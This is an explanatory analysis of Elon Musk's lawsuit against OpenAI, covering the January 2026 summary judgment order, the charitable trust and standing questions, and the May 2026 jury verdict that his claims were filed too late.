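The court decided that Musk had sued too late, without deciding whether his co-founders had broken a promise to him. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the evidence was disputed enough to need a trial. On May 18, nine jurors unanimously found that he had filed his two remaining claims against OpenAI after the legal deadlines. The judge accepted the verdict that morning and also dismissed his claim against Microsoft.

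### What the January order could settle

OpenAI asked for summary judgment on four claims: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense), fraud, and constructive fraud, which involves breaching a duty of trust. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on all four. Microsoft defeated two of the three claims against it but still had to face the claim that it knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties.

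On a motion for summary judgment, the judge must view the evidence in the light most favorable to the side opposing the motion. If a line in Brockman's notes could mean two things, Gonzalez Rogers had to assume the meaning that helped Musk. If Musk had asked for summary judgment, she would have had to read the same line in OpenAI's favor.

The order is therefore weak evidence that anyone deceived Musk. The judge wrote only that the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman intended to deceive him. But the order is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that day that the lawsuit was "baseless", since a claim with no evidence to support it shouldn't survive summary judgment.

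### Whether a donor can sue

OpenAI first argued that Musk lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim. Enforcing a charity's obligations is traditionally the attorney general's job, and letting donors sue whenever they disliked a decision would seriously burden charities.

Gonzalez Rogers found that California had moved away from the traditional rule. In 1964, its Supreme Court allowed people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charitable trust to sue. In 2005, a California appeals court let a donor sue after UCLA took money for a chair in heart and chest surgery and failed to appoint someone qualified. The judge also relied on the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of US trust law, whose third edition reversed the second by allowing the person who creates a charitable trust to sue to enforce it. OpenAI objected that California courts hadn't adopted this change.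 The judge replied that they regularly look to the third edition, and that Musk had a special interest in any case.

OpenAI also pointed out that Musk hadn't given it the money directly. Some went through YC.org, which acted as OpenAI's sponsor until OpenAI had its own tax-exempt status. The rest came from donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets a tax deduction immediately and later recommends which charities should receive the money, but the fund legally owns it. OpenAI argued that Musk gave up his rights when he gave up ownership of the money.

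OpenAI cited a case in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected a donor's complaint about the fees Charles Schwab charged his fund. Gonzalez Rogers thought the case was too different to help OpenAI, because Musk was suing the charity that received the money, not his fund over its fees, and the funds had followed his recommendations. She added that OpenAI's rule would make a "large swath" of charitable trusts harder to enforce, which seems right given how many wealthy donors use these funds.

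### Whether there was a trust

A gift to a charity for its general purposes doesn't create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose can. OpenAI said Musk had simply supported its work. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and be open source.

Gonzalez Rogers found a real dispute about whether Musk's donations had created a trust. She also rejected the idea that a donor must add special conditions when the gift already matches the charity's mission, which made Musk's task easier. According to the Restatement, money given to a hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust even if the hospital already does medical research. She thought the same reasoning applied to Musk's alleged conditions.

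The comparison is imperfect because medical research is a use for money, whereas "remain a nonprofit" restricts how the recipient organizes itself. A jury could have accepted that Musk gave money for safe, open AI research without accepting that he gave it on the condition that OpenAI always remain a nonprofit.

### What she took from Brockman's notes

All three of the post's comparisons concern material that Gonzalez Rogers also quotes in her account of the facts. But her analysis of the fraud claim uses only two lines from the notes, the one about "a lie" and the one about not being honest with Musk. She treats the reassurances of late 2017 and early 2018 as the possible false statements, and the two lines as possible evidence that Brockman knew the reassurances were false.

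The judge quoted the line about honesty in full, including the words "just without him", which Musk's lawyers had cut, but she still ruled against OpenAI. It is fair to criticize her summary for omitting the more careful statement Brockman drafted for Musk right after the line about "a lie". The omission probably didn't affect the ruling, because it was the jury's job to choose between an innocent and a guilty reading of the notes.

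OpenAI's other main point was that the reassurances came after Musk had given most of his money. Gonzalez Rogers said the timing might affect his damages or the deadline, but not whether the reassurances were false. On whether Musk had relied on the reassurances, she noted that he kept paying OpenAI's rent until September 2020. His testimony that he suspected a swindle in 2017 did not "conclusively establish" that he knew he couldn't trust them.

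### The deadline in January

OpenAI argued that Musk filed the fraud and unjust enrichment claims too late, and listed what he had been told in 2018 and 2019. Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually, and maintained that he discovered the basis for his claims in 2023. Judge Gonzalez Rogers left the question to the jury. She quoted an earlier ruling that a party asking a judge to decide this kind of issue without a trial has "an extremely difficult burden".

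According to the order on FindLaw, OpenAI challenged the charitable trust claim on only two grounds, standing and the lack of a specific purpose. It lost on both, but defeated the claim in May because it had been filed too late.

### The claims that reached the jury

Gonzalez Rogers had already made the trial much narrower than the lawsuit. In April 2025, she put the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely (Atkins (2025), in *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*). A year later, the parties agreed to her proposal to try liability first, with an advisory jury, and remedies separately (Berg (2026), in *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*). An advisory jury's verdict guides the judge but doesn't bind her.

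Musk dropped both fraud claims on April 24, three days before jury selection. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) report in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* that the judge agreed to his request to "streamline" the case. The jury would now consider breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with the claim that Microsoft had assisted the breach.

Musk's side gave simplicity as its only reason, and that may have been the real one. The fraud claims were also risky, because Musk would have had to persuade jurors that he reasonably believed his co-founders after testifying that he had felt tricked at the time. The trust claim avoided that problem, because a charity's leaders can misuse a gift without lying to the donor.

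In January, Brockman's notes had helped keep Musk's fraud claim in the case. Because of the decision, Musk no longer had that claim by the time jurors heard Brockman questioned about the notes for hours, and the notes mattered mostly as evidence of Brockman's motives and character.

Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told jurors that Musk had given his money without conditions, so he had no trust to enforce. Gonzalez Rogers stopped the two sides from arguing at length about AI safety and wouldn't let the lawyers respond to jurors' questions about it. With the jury out of the room, she called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was warning about a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit AI company.

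### Two questions out of eight

The lawyers finished their closing arguments on Thursday, May 14. The jury began deliberating at 8:30 the following Monday morning, while Gonzalez Rogers started hearing evidence on remedies. Paul Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, had been testifying for about an hour when a court official handed Gonzalez Rogers a note at 10:23, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

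MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reports that the jurors answered two of the eight questions on the verdict form. Both answers were about the deadline. Gonzalez Rogers told the court that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, which was why she had been ready to dismiss the claims "on the spot".

Reports differ on whether the jury decided the claim against Microsoft. The Daily Journal says the jury found for Microsoft on the deadline too. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) says jurors never reached the Microsoft question. Law360's version fits the verdict form better, because the jury gave two answers and there were two claims against OpenAI. The claim that Microsoft had assisted OpenAI failed once those two claims did. Law360 also reports that jurors didn't consider OpenAI's "unclean hands"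 defense, which was that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff.

Some coverage made the verdict sound broader than it was. The verdict was that OpenAI and its leaders weren't liable because Musk had sued too late. MLex's summary gives this reason, but the sentence before it wrongly describes the verdict as a finding that they "did not breach" the trust.

### The cut-off dates

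Musk filed the federal suit on August 5, 2024. The deadlines ran from the time he discovered, or should have discovered, the conduct he was complaining about. Counting back from the filing date therefore shows how recent that discovery had to be:

| Claim | Time limit | When Musk brought it | Cut-off for discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | August 5, 2024 | August 5, 2021 |
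| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | August 5, 2024 | August 5, 2022 |
| Microsoft's assistance | 3 years | November 2024 | November 14, 2021 |

If Musk knew or should have known before the cut-off, the claim was too late. Many news reports gave only the three-year limit. The two-year limit comes from the January order, in which Gonzalez Rogers treated unjust enrichment as a claim based on an unwritten agreement. The cut-off date for Microsoft comes from devtake, a small technology site, and fits with Musk adding Microsoft to the case in an amended complaint that November.

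Musk's abandoned state lawsuit made little difference. Even if he could have counted from its filing in February 2024, the first two cut-offs would have moved back only about five months, and the most damaging evidence was older than those earlier dates.

### Why his early knowledge was decisive

Musk said he had attached two conditions to his gifts, and his own messages counted against him on both. His March 2019 email shows he knew OpenAI had a for-profit arm. His September 2020 Twitter post, in which he called the exclusive license for GPT-3 "the opposite of open", shows he thought OpenAI had stopped being open. He wrote both messages before the earliest cut-off, and made his last payment almost eleven months before it.

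Musk answered that the real breach came with Microsoft's $10 billion investment, announced in January 2023. If jurors had accepted that, or even his testimony that he realized in late 2022 that he had been betrayed, he would have met both deadlines. He sent Altman his "bait and switch" message eleven weeks after the later of the two cut-off dates.

OpenAI kept its profit caps until October 2025, so the 2023 deal did not remove them. According to the Daily Journal, Musk's lawyers argued that it did. The 2023 investment was much larger than the earlier ones, but it used the same basic arrangement that Musk had been told about in 2018.

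His own side's account of the breach also created a problem for Musk. Molo told jurors that Altman and his colleagues had treated the nonprofit like a "shell" after 2019, when they moved its staff and intellectual property into the company. The move may have been Musk's best evidence that they had abandoned the charity's purpose, but it happened more than two years before the first cut-off. Musk could say that nobody had told him about the intellectual property, but a jury could easily answer that a donor who knew about the new company should have asked.

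The question of timing also made Molo's attack on Altman's honesty much weaker. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* quotes Molo saying of Altman in his closing argument, "if you don't believe him, they cannot win". But jurors could distrust everything Altman said and still conclude from Musk's own messages that he had sued too late. Molo's claim might have been true if the jury had been deciding what Altman promised in 2017.

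The verdict is consistent with the January order. In that order, Gonzalez Rogers asked whether a reasonable jury could believe Musk about when he learned the truth. Jurors heard him testify over three days in late April, including his remark that he read only the headline of the term sheet. In May, they didn't accept his account of when he learned the truth.

Jurors could have reached the verdict by deciding either that Musk noticed the alleged breach more than three years before he sued, or that he should have noticed it by then but wasn't paying attention. WNYC inferred that they thought he had noticed, but the verdict doesn't show which.

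### What nobody decided

Jurors didn't say whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. Law360 describes some of the evidence they would have had to weigh. In 2015, Altman texted Musk to ask him to donate $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they should discuss governance, because he didn't want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman told him he was planning a "pure play" nonprofit.

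Molo argued that this exchange made the donations conditional on a specific mission. It shows that, before he funded OpenAI, Musk cared about how it would be run. But "the wrong direction" is vague, and a jury might have wanted a more explicit term before concluding that OpenAI had accepted a legal duty.

The jury also didn't decide whether OpenAI had breached any such trust, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unfairly. It didn't consider whether they had committed fraud, because Musk had withdrawn those claims. Molo told the Daily Journal that he believed he would have won on the charitable trust. But *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Fortune's Jeremy Kahn, who wrote in the first week of the trial that most legal analysts considered the case weak.

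### "Calendar technicality" or a decision of substance?

Musk posted on X that the judge and jury had never ruled on the merits, "just on a calendar technicality". He also said that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and that "The only question is WHEN they did it!"

His description of the verdict is half right. Nobody ruled on the merits, but the jurors had to decide what he knew or should have known, which was one of the main factual disputes in the case. The verdict also doesn't support the rest of his post. A jury can decide that a claim is late without deciding that the defendant did anything wrong, and no court has found that anyone stole a charity.

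Savitt told reporters outside the courthouse, "It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one." He has a point, because filing deadlines exist partly to keep trials from depending on old memories. Musk says he received spoken assurances that nobody wrote down, and Brockman was describing a meeting from more than eight years earlier. If Musk had sued in 2019, witnesses would have remembered more, and OpenAI could have changed course before investors put billions into the new structure.

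But Savitt claimed far more than the jury had decided. He said it had found that Musk was holding his claims back as a weapon against a competitor, and that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts". Neither of the two questions the jurors answered was about Musk's motive, and finding that he sued too late doesn't mean his account of a broken promise was false.

Murray and Andhov call a verdict like this "a statement about timing, not purpose". They see the case as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold nonprofits to their purposes. Donors may have little harm to show if they sue early, and may lose the right to sue if they wait to see how things turn out.

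### The appeal

According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit and said the case had created "a precedent to loot charities". That exaggerates the case's legal effect, because a jury's finding about what one donor knew doesn't bind other courts.

Musk doesn't appear to have taken the case any further by early December 2026, as no notice of appeal, Ninth Circuit brief or motion for a new trial seems to have become public. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports only that he planned to appeal, although its headline suggests that he had already done so in May. xAI's July appeal concerns its separate trade-secrets suit.

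Gonzalez Rogers also said on May 18 that she would issue a short written ruling. If she has issued one, it attracted little attention. OpenAI says on its web page about Musk that "the court has affirmed" the verdict. Lawyers usually say "affirmed" when a higher court upholds a decision, but OpenAI most likely means that Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's finding.

The delay may be procedural. In federal court, a party usually can't appeal until the judge has dealt with every claim, unless she enters a separate judgment on some of them. Nine of Musk's claims, mostly about antitrust, and OpenAI's counterclaims were left for a second phase. In July, Musk won the order that could revive the antitrust claims, as Swift and Wilts reported, so the case in Oakland was still going two months after the verdict.

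Any appeal by Musk would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Goldman reports that the judge hinted at this after the verdict. Murray and Andhov expect the appeal to be limited to a narrow legal question, perhaps when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won, he would probably get a second trial rather than a ruling that OpenAI had broken its promises. OpenAI could also ask the Ninth Circuit to uphold the result on other grounds, such as that a donor in Musk's position had no right to sue.
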